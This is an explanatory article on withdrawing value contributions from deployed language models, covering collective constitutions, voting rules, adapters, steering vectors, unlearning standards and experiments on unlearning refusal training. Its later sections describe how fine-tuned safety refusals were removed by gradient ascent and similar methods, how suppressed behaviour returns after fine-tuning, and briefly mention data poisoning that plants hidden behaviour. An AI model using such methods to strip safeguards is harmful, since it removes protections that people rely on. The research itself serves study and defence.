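# Value contributions that can be withdrawn from a deployed language model

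## What it means to contribute a value to a model and withdraw it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets through training, and on the text it is given when it runs. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set, so that it answers helpfully and declines some requests. The developer's own staff mostly decide what counts as a good answer during fine-tuning, but outsiders can also help decide by writing principles, ranking answers or providing texts. Such an input is a value contribution if its purpose is to change what the model treats as right, important or off limits, and if it can be traced to a person or group, called the contributor. The deployer is the organisation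 that runs the model, and revocation is the removal of a contribution from a model in use, at the contributor's request.

### Principles written by a thousand people

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot, as described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The organisers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography, and asked them to use Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not meet, such as asking the AI to report crimes, which left 275 statements.

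To choose among these, the researchers used a score with the name group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement *s*, the score multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees by the same chance for the other group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

A statement that one group dislikes therefore scores low, however popular it is with the other. The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for its model, Claude. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions, and Anthropic (2023) counted 75 principles in the finished document.

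In the training method, Constitutional AI, a grader model selects which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and many of these selections then guide the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad knowledge test, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a bias test. It also tended to agree with its own principles when researchers quoted them, while the other model tended to disagree with them.

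Two years later, OpenAI ran a different kind of exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to every prompt and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model then inferred what changes these people would want to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed with the existing Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes and deferred or rejected others, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. Individual participants cannot identify any sentence in the Spec as their own contribution.

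The documents have also changed. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a new text in January 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Spec around five values. Neither rewrite changes a model already trained on the older text.

### Withdrawal takes two steps

Suppose that 100 people vote on the principle "The model should tell users when it disagrees with them", and that a principle needs 60 votes to pass. It gets 62. Some months later, three of its supporters ask to withdraw their contributions. The deployer first has to work out what the group would have chosen without them. The count falls to 59, so the principle no longer passes. The deployer has a reason to change the model only because the group's choice is different, and it must now change a model whose training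 included the principle.

The first step depends on the rule's exact wording. If the rule had required 60 *per cent* of the votes cast, the three supporters' withdrawal would have reduced the total as well as the votes in favour, leaving 59 out of 97, or 60.8 per cent, and the principle would have stayed. Under that rule, five supporters withdrawing would leave the principle exactly at the threshold (57 out of 95), and a sixth withdrawal would remove it.

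The rule in Collective Constitutional AI was less sensitive to withdrawals. The 38,252 votes average at most about 139 for each of the 275 surviving statements, so suppose that 77 of 90 voters in the larger opinion group and 43 of 50 in the smaller group agreed with a statement. If we use these shares as the estimated chances of agreement, the statement's score is 0.736. Losing one supporter lowers the score by between 0.001 and 0.003. Nine supporters from the larger group, or five from the smaller one, would have to withdraw to bring it below the cutoff of 0.723. Scores in the experiment ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, so one person's withdrawal could have changed the outcome only for a statement very near the cutoff.

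Most single withdrawals, then, change nothing at the first step, because removing one voter among a thousand leaves the constitution the same. A developer who had left that vote out from the beginning would have got the same model. The deployer can therefore honour the request in full and the contributor will see no difference, which may be disappointing.

The researchers filled a fixed number of places from the top of a ranking, so if a withdrawal pushes one statement out, the next one down takes its place. The people who withdrew may never have seen the replacement, or may dislike it. A separate difficulty arises when someone withdraws a statement they wrote. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, describes three public statements against racism and sexism that the team combined into one principle. If the person who wrote "AI should not encourage racism"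 withdraws it, the other two statements still support nearly all of the combined wording. Somebody then has to decide whether the principle stays, because the voting rule doesn't cover this case.

A contribution also has to be found before it can be withdrawn. Huang and colleagues collected no names and knew participants only by a random ID. This was good for privacy, but it means a participant could withdraw her votes today only if she or someone else had kept a record linking her to her ID.

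Other kinds of contribution don't involve voting. When a developer trains a model directly on people's rankings, a ranking doesn't have to pass a threshold to count, and each one has some effect on the model, usually a tiny one. If a person withdraws, the deployer can easily remove her rankings from the data. The only difficulty is removing their effect from the model.

Deleting a line from a constitution does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. The grader applied the principle to many pairs of answers, and fine-tuning based on its verdicts changed the model's weights. In the experiment, replacing the whole constitution barely changed scores on general benchmarks, so removing one of 75 principles would probably not show up on them. A deployer who ran those benchmarks before and after the removal and found no difference would have learned very little about whether the principle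 was gone.

### Where a contribution can live

How hard the second step is depends mainly on where the deployer put the contribution.

Fine-tuning on each new contribution changes the same model weights, so after a few rounds no weight belongs to any one contributor. Constitutional AI and most training on preference judgements work this way. To withdraw a contribution, the deployer has to train the model further or retrain it from a point before the contribution was added.

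An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the base model, meaning the model as it was before the contribution, stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The base model multiplies by a table of numbers *W*, and a model with LoRA multiplies by *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, and a rank-8 adapter adds about 65,000. The deployer can unload *BA*, which leaves *W* as it was.

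In a *retrieval store*, the contribution stays as text. The system searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the model's input. A hospital's ethics committee might keep its guidance on end-of-life care in such a store, and the model would read it each time somebody asked about the subject. Deleting the document stops the system from copying it into the input, although copies may survive in search indexes and caches.

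A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the deployer adds to a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. This pushes the model's behaviour in one direction, such as towards candour or caution. An activation *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength of the push. Developers often compute *v* from contrasting examples, which can come from a contributor. Setting *α* to zero stops the push.

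### Four standards of removal

"We have removed your contribution" can mean at least four things, and a deployer that says so ought to say which.

In the weakest sense, a value has been withdrawn when the behaviour it produced no longer appears in tests. Suppose a contributor withdraws a principle about candour, and the deployer fine-tunes the model to give bland, noncommittal answers wherever the principle used to show. Testers run several hundred prompts and see no trace of it. The deployer has met the test standard without switching anything off, and what the model learned from the principle may still be in its weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, collect results from other researchers who recovered supposedly forgotten material by paraphrasing the question, asking in another language or fine-tuning the model a little more. In some cases, storing the weights at lower precision,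 a routine way to save memory, was enough.

A deployer can go further and switch off the component that held the contribution by unloading the adapter, deleting the document or setting the steering strength to zero. Whether this returns the model to an earlier state depends on what happened in between. Suppose the deployer fine-tuned the base model on logged conversations, and the adapter was active during many of them. Some of the value then remains in the shared weights after the adapter is unloaded, because the base model learned from text that the adapter influenced. If the base model stayed frozen, unloading the adapter also restores the earlier state.

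A deployer can meet the earlier-state standard, for example, by restoring a copy of the model saved before the contribution. Those weights contain nothing of the contribution because they predate it, but restoring them also removes every later contribution.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and training on a contribution moves it halfway towards the value the contributor wants. Ana wants 10, so her contribution moves the weight to 5. Ben wants 4, so his contribution then moves it to 4.5. After that, Ana withdraws her contribution.

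| What the deployer does | Weight afterwards | What becomes of Ben's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | Still there |
| Restores the copy from before Ana | 0 | Lost |
| Subtracts the 5 that Ana's training added | −0.5 | Pushes the wrong way |
| Trains from the start on Ben alone | 2 | Still there |

Subtraction gives the strangest result, although it looks reasonable. Ana's contribution had already moved the weight past Ben's target, so training on his contribution lowered it by 0.5. Without hers, his would have raised it by 2. Because Ben's step depended on Ana's, subtracting hers does not leave his as it would have been without her. Real fine-tuning has the same property, since each update starts from the weights left by the previous updates.

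The last row is the retraining reference, the model that the same training would have produced without the contribution. Matching it is the strongest of the four standards. Yoon and colleagues define this as follows. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to remove and Train the training procedure. Training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), so Train(*D*) is a probability distribution over possible models. A removal procedure is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as Train(*D* without *F*). It is approximate, to within a tolerance *τ*, if the distance between the two distributions is at most *τ*.

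There are several ways to measure that distance. A popular one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. It requires that for any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[removed model in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + *δ*

and the same with the two models swapped. With *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at zero, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one model than under the other. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, stress that exactness is a statement about these whole distributions. Two models that agree on a finite list of prompts have not met it.

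Deletion is exact when the procedure itself guarantees equality with the reference. Any difference that remains after a removal is a residual effect. For a constitution chosen by vote, the definition has to cover both steps of a withdrawal, so the reference is the model that the developer would have trained on whatever list of principles the remaining voters produce.

The retraining standard rules out more of one contributor's influence than the other standards do, but a model can meet it and still fail the test standard. If two hundred other people also asked for honesty, a model retrained without Ana's contribution will still be honest because of theirs, so a tester looking for her value will find it.

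### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers call the attempt to undo training "machine unlearning", but they disagree about what the term covers. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for removals that specify exactly which data to remove and aim for the retraining reference. They object that papers on language models also use it for training a model to refuse, making a string of words less likely, overwriting a fact, and filtering the output. These methods may be useful, but on their view none of them is unlearning, and using the same term for all of them makes it easy to mistake suppressing an answer for removing what the model learned. They report that a well-known benchmark, TOFU, compares the treated model with a retrained one, but that several later papers used TOFU without this comparison and counted the absence of the old answer as success.

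Other researchers deliberately use "unlearning" more loosely. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also define the ideal result as a model retrained without the data. But they classify existing methods by intention, and count as unlearning both those meant to remove what the model learned and those meant only to block its expression. They include both because a company that wants to stop its model explaining how to make a weapon may need only suppression, while compliance with a data-protection law may require removal. They also report growing evidence that many methods designed for removal behave like suppression on close inspection, which somewhat weakens a classification by intention.

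The best objection to the strict definition is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a model from scratch for comparison, and nobody does this with a frontier model to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues answer that the expense of meeting a standard does not change what the standard means. They say a developer who cannot retrain should either name the closest substitute it has, such as the last copy of the model saved before the data was added, or make a weaker claim. They are open to keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence.

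Another objection is that people may not want the retrained model, because it can invent answers where it has lost information and can still produce the disputed material if other training data contains it. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but say they concern a different goal. A deployer that wants the model never to say something, whatever the source, is setting a policy about outputs and should judge the result as policy.

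For values, the strict side has the better case. A fact or a passage from a novel at least gives testers a string of words to look for, whereas a value appears in how a model handles situations that its contributor never mentioned. Yoon and colleagues call something similar a derived capability, meaning a competence that comes from the data but extends beyond the examples in it. One of their cases is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to cause some hidden behaviour. Researchers who tried to undo such attacks found that existing unlearning methods often left the behaviour in place. A value contribution is benign, but it too uses a modest number of examples to produce a wide and indirect effect, so a model may well keep acting on the examples after it stops repeating them.

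It helps to define unlearning as further training meant to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining from the start, even if the attempt fails.

### What the law gives a contributor

European law comes closest to a right of revocation. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, though anything the organisation lawfully did before the withdrawal remains lawful. Article 17 adds a right to erasure. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, a person can ask an organisation to delete personal data that it no longer needs or processed unlawfully, or for which the person has withdrawn consent. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. This duty could matter here because Anthropic's partnership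 and OpenAI both published their participants' input as open datasets.

The duty to delete a row from a dataset may or may not extend to the model trained on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, of December 2024, and declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. Whether a model is anonymous depends, case by case, on how likely it is that someone could extract the personal data from it or obtain the data through ordinary queries. Enforcement is also unsettled. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 and that a court later overturned the decision.

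All of these rights apply only to personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable living person. The statement "The AI should be respectful", stored under a random ID that nobody can link to anyone, is probably not personal data. A ranking with a paragraph of explanation, tied to a user account and mentioning the writer's religion, very likely is. Even then, the rights cover only the information about the writer. If a developer has turned her paragraph into a general rule about how to discuss faith, and the model reveals nothing about her, the Board's test gives her little basis for a claim over the rule.

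Groups have weaker withdrawal rights than individuals because the GDPR protects only natural persons. A church, trade union or medical association that supplies principles in its own name has no right to have them erased. What it can withdraw depends on what the deployer agreed to when it accepted the principles.

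## Unlearning a safety stage that was fine-tuned into the weights

A medical association might supply several thousand questions that a model should decline, under a contract that lets the association withdraw them. If it does withdraw them after the deployer has fine-tuned the model on them, the deployer has to undo that training in weights that other training has also changed. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They taught language models to refuse unsafe requests, taught them other things before or after, and then tried to remove the refusals by further training. The result depended heavily on when the model had learned to refuse.

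### How a lesson spreads through the weights

Fine-tuning processes examples in small batches. For each batch, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to the desired answers and how a slight change in each trainable weight would affect that probability. These slopes, one per weight, make up the gradient. The program then moves all the trainable weights slightly in the direction that makes the desired answers more probable, and goes on to the next batch. Training a model to refuse therefore changes a great many weights slightly, and later training changes the same weights again.

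A large model also has far more weights than it needs to fit a few thousand examples, so many different settings of the weights give nearly the same answers. Two models can pass the same tests and still differ internally, and the difference may appear only after further training, such as unlearning.

Yu and colleagues trained with LoRA throughout, but they treated every finished model as a single whole and did not try unloading an adapter.

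### What the three methods reward

Researchers call the withdrawn examples the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. The obvious way to unlearn a forget set is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. It rewards a model for making the example answers less probable, instead of more probable as in ordinary training. The reward has no limit, so a model that has practically stopped giving an answer can still improve its score by making the answer even rarer, while getting worse at everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent soon led a model to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

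Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. It rewards the model for giving the forget-set answers less often than it did before unlearning, and the reward levels off as those answers become rarer. Let *r* be an answer's current probability divided by its original probability. In a simple version of NPO, each example's gradient is 2*r*/(1 + *r*) times what it would be under gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1, falls to 1/5 when the answer is 1/9 as probable as it was originally, and falls to 1/50 when it is 1/99 as probable.

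*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes NPO's comparison with the original model. The comparison can lead NPO to push down answers that were already improbable in that model further than needed, while doing too little to suppress answers it had learned thoroughly. The paper's variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison and rewards low probability directly, again with diminishing returns.

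All three methods can run on the model and the forget set alone. Yu and colleagues call a method local if the only gradients it uses come from the forget set. Such methods need little compute because their running time depends on the size of the withdrawn contribution, not the size of the rest of the training data. However, none of the three losses compares the model with one retrained without the forget set. They reward moving away from certain answers, some of which the retrained model might still give occasionally.

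### The same four lessons in four orders

The experiment used five models from the open Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. Each went through four stages of fine-tuning: 4,000 examples of following instructions, 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, 8,000 school maths problems, and 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, all opening with much the same apology. The researchers put the safety stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in a fixed order. For each base model, they then used each method to unlearn the refusals from all four versions, following the same procedure for every version, which produced 60 unlearned models. They kept the models and the safety data private because unlearning refusals weakens a safeguard.

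The other stages come in the same order in all four training runs, so removing the safety stage from any of them leaves the same run: instructions, authors, maths. All four versions of a model therefore share one retraining reference, and a method that reached it would make them alike.

They did not become alike. The table gives the forget scores under gradient ascent, which measure how much the average log probability of the standard refusal and about 20 rewordings of it fell. A higher score means refusals became rarer.

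| Position of the safety stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

If these are natural logarithms, a score of 7.89 means that a typical refusal became about 2,700 times less probable, and a score of 0.18 that it became about 16 per cent less probable. The procedure was the same in both cases. For the largest Qwen model with the safety stage last, refusals actually became more probable. (The two largest models got a gentler form of unlearning, so their scores don't compare directly with the others.)

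The bottom row shows what Yu and colleagues call the recency effect, in which a model forgets a training stage most slowly when that stage came last. They report one exception among their 15 combinations of model and method, although their figures show two, both for Qwen models under SimNPO. The rows above show no clear pattern. Two models forgot the safety stage fastest when it came first, one when it came second and two when it came third, so a deployer could not assume that older contributions are easier to remove.

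One possible explanation is that a model is nearly certain of what it has just practised, and gradients are small where a model is nearly certain. This can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the Llama models the researchers found versions that gave almost identical predictions before unlearning, on both the refusals and the retained material, and then drifted apart within a few steps. This is also the most telling result in the experiment. A forget score measures the fall from a model's own starting point, so models with different starting points should fall by different amounts if they are to reach the same reference. Different starting points can't explain why versions that began with almost identical predictions separated under the same treatment.

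The side effects also varied with the order of the stages. Under gradient ascent, the largest Qwen model gained 6 points in school maths accuracy when the safety stage came first and lost about 22 when it came third. The Llama model with 13 billion weights got better at maths in every ordering, perhaps because it had been refusing to answer some of the problems, but the gain was 12 points in one ordering and 36 in another. Slower forgetting often came with milder side effects, but not always. The smallest Qwen model with the safety stage last had the lowest forget score of its four versions under gradient ascent, yet it lost 55 points in maths.

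Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test of how deep the forgetting went. They took 40 unsafe prompts and wrote three replies to each: a refusal and two differently worded replies that complied. They taught a Llama model with 3 billion weights the three sets of replies in all six possible orders, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings by gradient ascent. In four orders, only that wording became improbable. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less probable than the refusal, and in both cases the model had learned the targeted wording first. That pattern is suggestive, but six runs on one small model can't establish a rule. The four shallow cases are the worrying ones for a contributor of values, because her principle might vanish from the sentences the deployer used for unlearning but persist in other wordings.

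Even the order of examples *during* unlearning can matter. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that, in image classifiers, presenting the same forget set in a different order changed the balance between what the model forgot and what it kept.

### A gap that grows with every step

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this happens, using the much simpler setting of linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Suppose two such models learn from the same two datasets, one from A then B and the other from B then A. Each stage fits its own data while staying near the weights from the stage before. With probability one, the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

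Let *d*(*t*) be the average squared difference between their predictions on test data after *t* steps of unlearning. The theorem states that, from some step onwards,

*d*(*t*) ≥ *C* × (1 + *ρ*)^(2*t*)

Both *C* and *ρ* are positive. *C* depends on how far apart the models started, counting only the differences that the forget set affects, and on how clearly those differences show up on the test data. *ρ* grows with the step size and with how strongly the forget set affects them. With *ρ* at 0.1, 50 steps multiply the lower bound by 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

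In the single-weight model from the previous section, Ana wanted 10 and Ben wanted 4. Training on Ana and then Ben left the weight at 4.5, while the reverse order leaves it at 6. If Ana withdraws, retraining without her gives 2 in both cases, so 2 is the reference for unlearning. Gradient ascent on squared error pushes the weight away from Ana's target in proportion to its current distance from that target. We assume here that each step multiplies the distance from 10 by 1.1.

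| Steps of unlearning | Ana trained first | Ben trained first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The model that learned from Ana first passes close to the reference at step 4 and the other one at step 7, so no single number of steps suits both. By step 50 they would be about 176 apart, and the squared gap would be 13,800 times what it was.

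The general argument works the same way. Suppose a deployer accepts an unlearned model if its average squared difference from the reference is at most *ε*. Two models that both pass are each within √*ε* of the reference, so they are at most 2√*ε* apart, and their average squared difference is at most 4*ε*. If that difference exceeds 4*ε*, at least one model has failed. If *C* is 0.0001 and *ε* is 0.01, the lower bound exceeds that limit at step 32, provided the theorem's starting step is no later than that. The difference doesn't show which model failed, and both may have.

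### From regression to language models

The exponential rate probably does not carry over to language models. It comes from squared error, whose gradient grows as the model gets further from the answer. Language models learn from log probabilities, where the gradient levels off. Zhang and colleagues analysed gradient ascent in logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities, and proved that under certain conditions its weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO they drift only as the logarithm of that number. Two models that each drift at a steady pace can't separate exponentially, so the factor of 13,800 applies only to the squared-error regression model.

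There is no reason to expect unlearning to cancel a difference left by training order, and this may well carry over to a safety stage. The evidence for language models is experimental and fairly good. The divergence appeared in two model families, under all three methods, at several learning rates and with two learning-rate schedules. Because of the expense, the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds only on small models. With four seeds on the smallest Qwen model, the uncertainty bands were narrow in the first steps and widened as unlearning went on. A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers compared the models with one another and not with a retrained one, so the results show that the four versions can't all be right, but not how far wrong any of them is.

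Yu and colleagues conclude that when a model has learned in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowing the order of the stages, matching the retraining reference, and being local. Their experiments leave out methods that use the retain set, prepare the training run for later removal, or come with a mathematical certificate, because all of these assume more access to the data or the model.

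These are large exclusions. Many developers who use NPO add a term that rewards the model for maintaining its performance on retained examples, which means the method is no longer strictly local. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on invented authors, only this version made the model meaningfully forget a tenth of the authors while largely preserving its other abilities. Yu and colleagues reply that a model tends to need more retained data the more varied its learning has been, which makes the approach expensive for a general-purpose assistant. Exact deletion avoids this problem by planning for removal or by retraining, but has its own cost.

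A deployer that trained its own model can look up the training order in its records. One that fine-tuned somebody else's downloaded model often can't. But the records are necessary, not sufficient. In the example with Ana and Ben, knowing the order tells the deployer when to stop. With billions of weights, there may be no stopping point at which the model matches the reference, and nobody has yet shown how a local method should use the history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Princeton Language and Intelligence's web summary of the study, adds that comparisons between unlearning methods are unfair if they ignore training order, because different methods react to it differently. A vendor's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well its method will work on a model with a different history.

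A related limit holds even without stages. Suppose that several people each name the level of risk at which a model should start to refuse, and that training keeps only the lowest. Ana says 3 and Ben says 5, so the model refuses from 3 upwards. If Carla had taken Ben's place and said 9, the model would have been the same. When Ana withdraws, the correct threshold is 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but a method given only the model and Ana's number has the same input in both cases, so it can't be right in both. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves a general version of this and applies it to several standard learning methods, though not to language models. Storing information that ordinary training discards removes the obstacle, but for threshold learners like this one, the amount stored must grow at least in proportion to the number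 of examples that people may withdraw. A model built for this kind of removal must therefore store more information about everyone's data, which contributors may not welcome.

### Behaviour that comes back

Deployers continue training their models after a removal, so Xu and colleagues treat persistence (whether the removal survives later updates) separately from test results immediately after unlearning. Many removals hold up poorly under later updates.

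Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model using either NPO or RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on school maths or on sorting news articles. The knowledge came back as training went on, even though neither task was related to dangerous biology. RMU made the model forget more thoroughly at first, but its effect wore off faster.

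In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that training on similarly worded sentences restored unlearned information more than training on related subjects did. They made a model forget the names of certain invented authors and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Questions about the same authors' birthplaces or jobs brought back few of the names, while questions asking for the full names of *other* authors, with the same wording, brought back many more. The researchers concluded that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, and the names to a lesser degree, so later training that restored the phrasing also restored the names. Rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning largely prevented this.

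If the same mechanism applies to values, the refusals in the Princeton experiment would be vulnerable, because they all began with nearly the same apology. This is a conjecture, since research on the return of unlearned behaviour has mostly dealt with facts and hazardous knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives it some theoretical support. In its account, unlearning can make an answer improbable but leave intact the structure that earlier training built, and training on harmless text whose gradients overlap with that structure then revives the answer. The account covers what a model learned in fine-tuning, including most of its values, but not what it learned in its original training.

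A value that returns after unlearning may not come from Ana's contribution. A model that never saw her contribution could pick up a similar value from new data, so the unlearned model should be compared with a retrained model that has had the same later training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. It also describes an earlier study of image classifiers in which most of the unlearned models recovered forgotten material after training on retained data alone, while a retrained model stayed robust.

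Defences have improved. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that makes the unlearned model less sensitive to later fine-tuning, which improved robustness by an average of 23% over RMU across six tasks. But such a defence can prevent relearning simply by making the model hard to teach anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating a later update on two copies of the model, one with the defence and one without. The method penalises the defended copy for differing from the other on retained material, but does not penalise changes that the update makes to both. On average across the tests, it reduced the return of forgotten material after harmless training by 9.9 percentage points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5.

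None of this makes a removal permanent. In the tests reported in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method, old or new, withstood fine-tuning aimed at reversing it. The paper suggests saving the weight change that unlearning made and adding it again after each later round of training, which takes little compute. The deployer can do this while it controls the weights, but not for copies that other people download and fine-tune.

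## Removing an early contribution after later safety training

Sometimes a developer needs to remove something a model learned before its safety training while keeping the effects of that training. Suppose a clinic lets a developer fine-tune a model on facts about its patients, and the developer then trains the model to refuse questions about them. If the clinic withdraws the facts, the model should still refuse, because people may continue to ask about the patients by name and it might otherwise make up answers. John Sweeney, a researcher at the company Sideplane AI, tested a case like this in June 2026. He removed facts rather than values, but an early value contribution raises the same difficulty, because the later training started from weights that the contribution had already changed.

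### Subtracting what a contribution added

A simple remedy is to save the weights before and after each contribution and subtract the difference if the contributor withdraws. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) calls this difference a task vector, and calls adding and subtracting such vectors task arithmetic. If the weights were *a* before the contribution and *a* + *u* after it, the task vector is *u*. If no other training has followed, subtracting *u* gives back exactly *a*, which is also the retraining reference.

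The best-known results for subtraction come from applying it to a model that was never trained on the unwanted data. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, recorded the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Gradient ascent on the same kind of comments, by contrast, destroyed the model's ability to predict text. The subtraction pushed the model past its starting point, towards the opposite of what the comments taught. A contributor who withdraws a value is asking for a return to the starting point, so a very low score on the withdrawn behaviour may mean that the deployer has subtracted too much.

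### What later training does to an earlier change

In the single-weight example, subtracting Ana's 5 from the final weight of 4.5 gave −0.5, but the retraining reference was 2. Ben's training halves the distance between the weight and his target wherever the weight starts, so it also halved the difference Ana had made. Only 2.5 of her 5 was left, and subtracting that from 4.5 gives the reference value of 2. The deployer has to subtract the contribution as changed by later training, but the record contains only its original value.

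With one weight, a deployer can correct this by subtracting half of the recorded change. With two weights, later training can also turn the change in a new direction. Suppose that a contribution moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and that the safety stage is a single step that takes any weights (*x*, *y*) to

(0.8*x* + 0.3*y* + 0.5, 0.3*x* + 0.5*y* + 1)

Without the contribution, safety training starts at (0, 0) and ends at (0.5, 1), which is the reference. With the contribution, it starts at (1, 0) and ends at (1.3, 1.3). The difference between the two runs is therefore (1, 0) before safety training and (0.8, 0.3) after it.

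| What the deployer subtracts | Weights afterwards | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.3, 1.3) | 0.85 |
| The recorded change, (1, 0) | (0.3, 1.3) | 0.36 |
| 0.8 times the recorded change | (0.5, 1.3) | 0.30 |
| The transported change, (0.8, 0.3) | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 |

No multiple of (1, 0) affects the second weight, so the best single subtraction still leaves an error of 0.3 there.

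The general formula follows the same reasoning. Let *T*(*w*) be the weights that the safety stage produces when it starts from *w*, with the same examples in the same order. The model in use is *T*(*a* + *u*) and the reference is *T*(*a*). For a small *u*,

*T*(*a* + *u*) = *T*(*a*) + *Ju* + error

Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how much each final weight changes when each starting weight changes slightly, and the vector *Ju* is the transported change. The error is at most a constant times the squared length of *u*, so halving *u* cuts this limit to a quarter. "To first order" means ignoring errors of this kind.

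Sweeney writes *Ju* as *u* + *r*, where *r* is the part that later training added. He calls *r* the sidecar, and his edit subtracts the two parts with separate strengths:

edited model = *T*(*a* + *u*) − *λu* − *γr*

Plain subtraction sets *γ* to zero, which leaves (1 − *λ*)*u* + *r* plus the error. Changing *λ* can cancel only the part of *r* that lies along *u*. Setting both *λ* and *γ* to 1 leaves only the error. In the two-weight example, *r* is (−0.2, 0.3).

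A language model has too many weights for anyone to write down *J*. Sweeney estimates *Ju* by running the safety stage from *a* + *u* and from *a* − *u* and halving the difference between the results. The first run produced the deployed model, so the method needs one extra run.

How much later training alters an earlier change probably depends on what the later training teaches. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model with 1 billion weights facts about invented authors, then trained it on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. To remove some of the authors, they took a copy of the model from before it learned these facts, fine-tuned it on the unwanted authors, and subtracted the resulting change from the final model. The edited model and a retrained model each avoided the true answer to 83% of questions about these authors. On a stricter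 test, the edited model's answers were closest to the retrained model's for only 45% of the questions.

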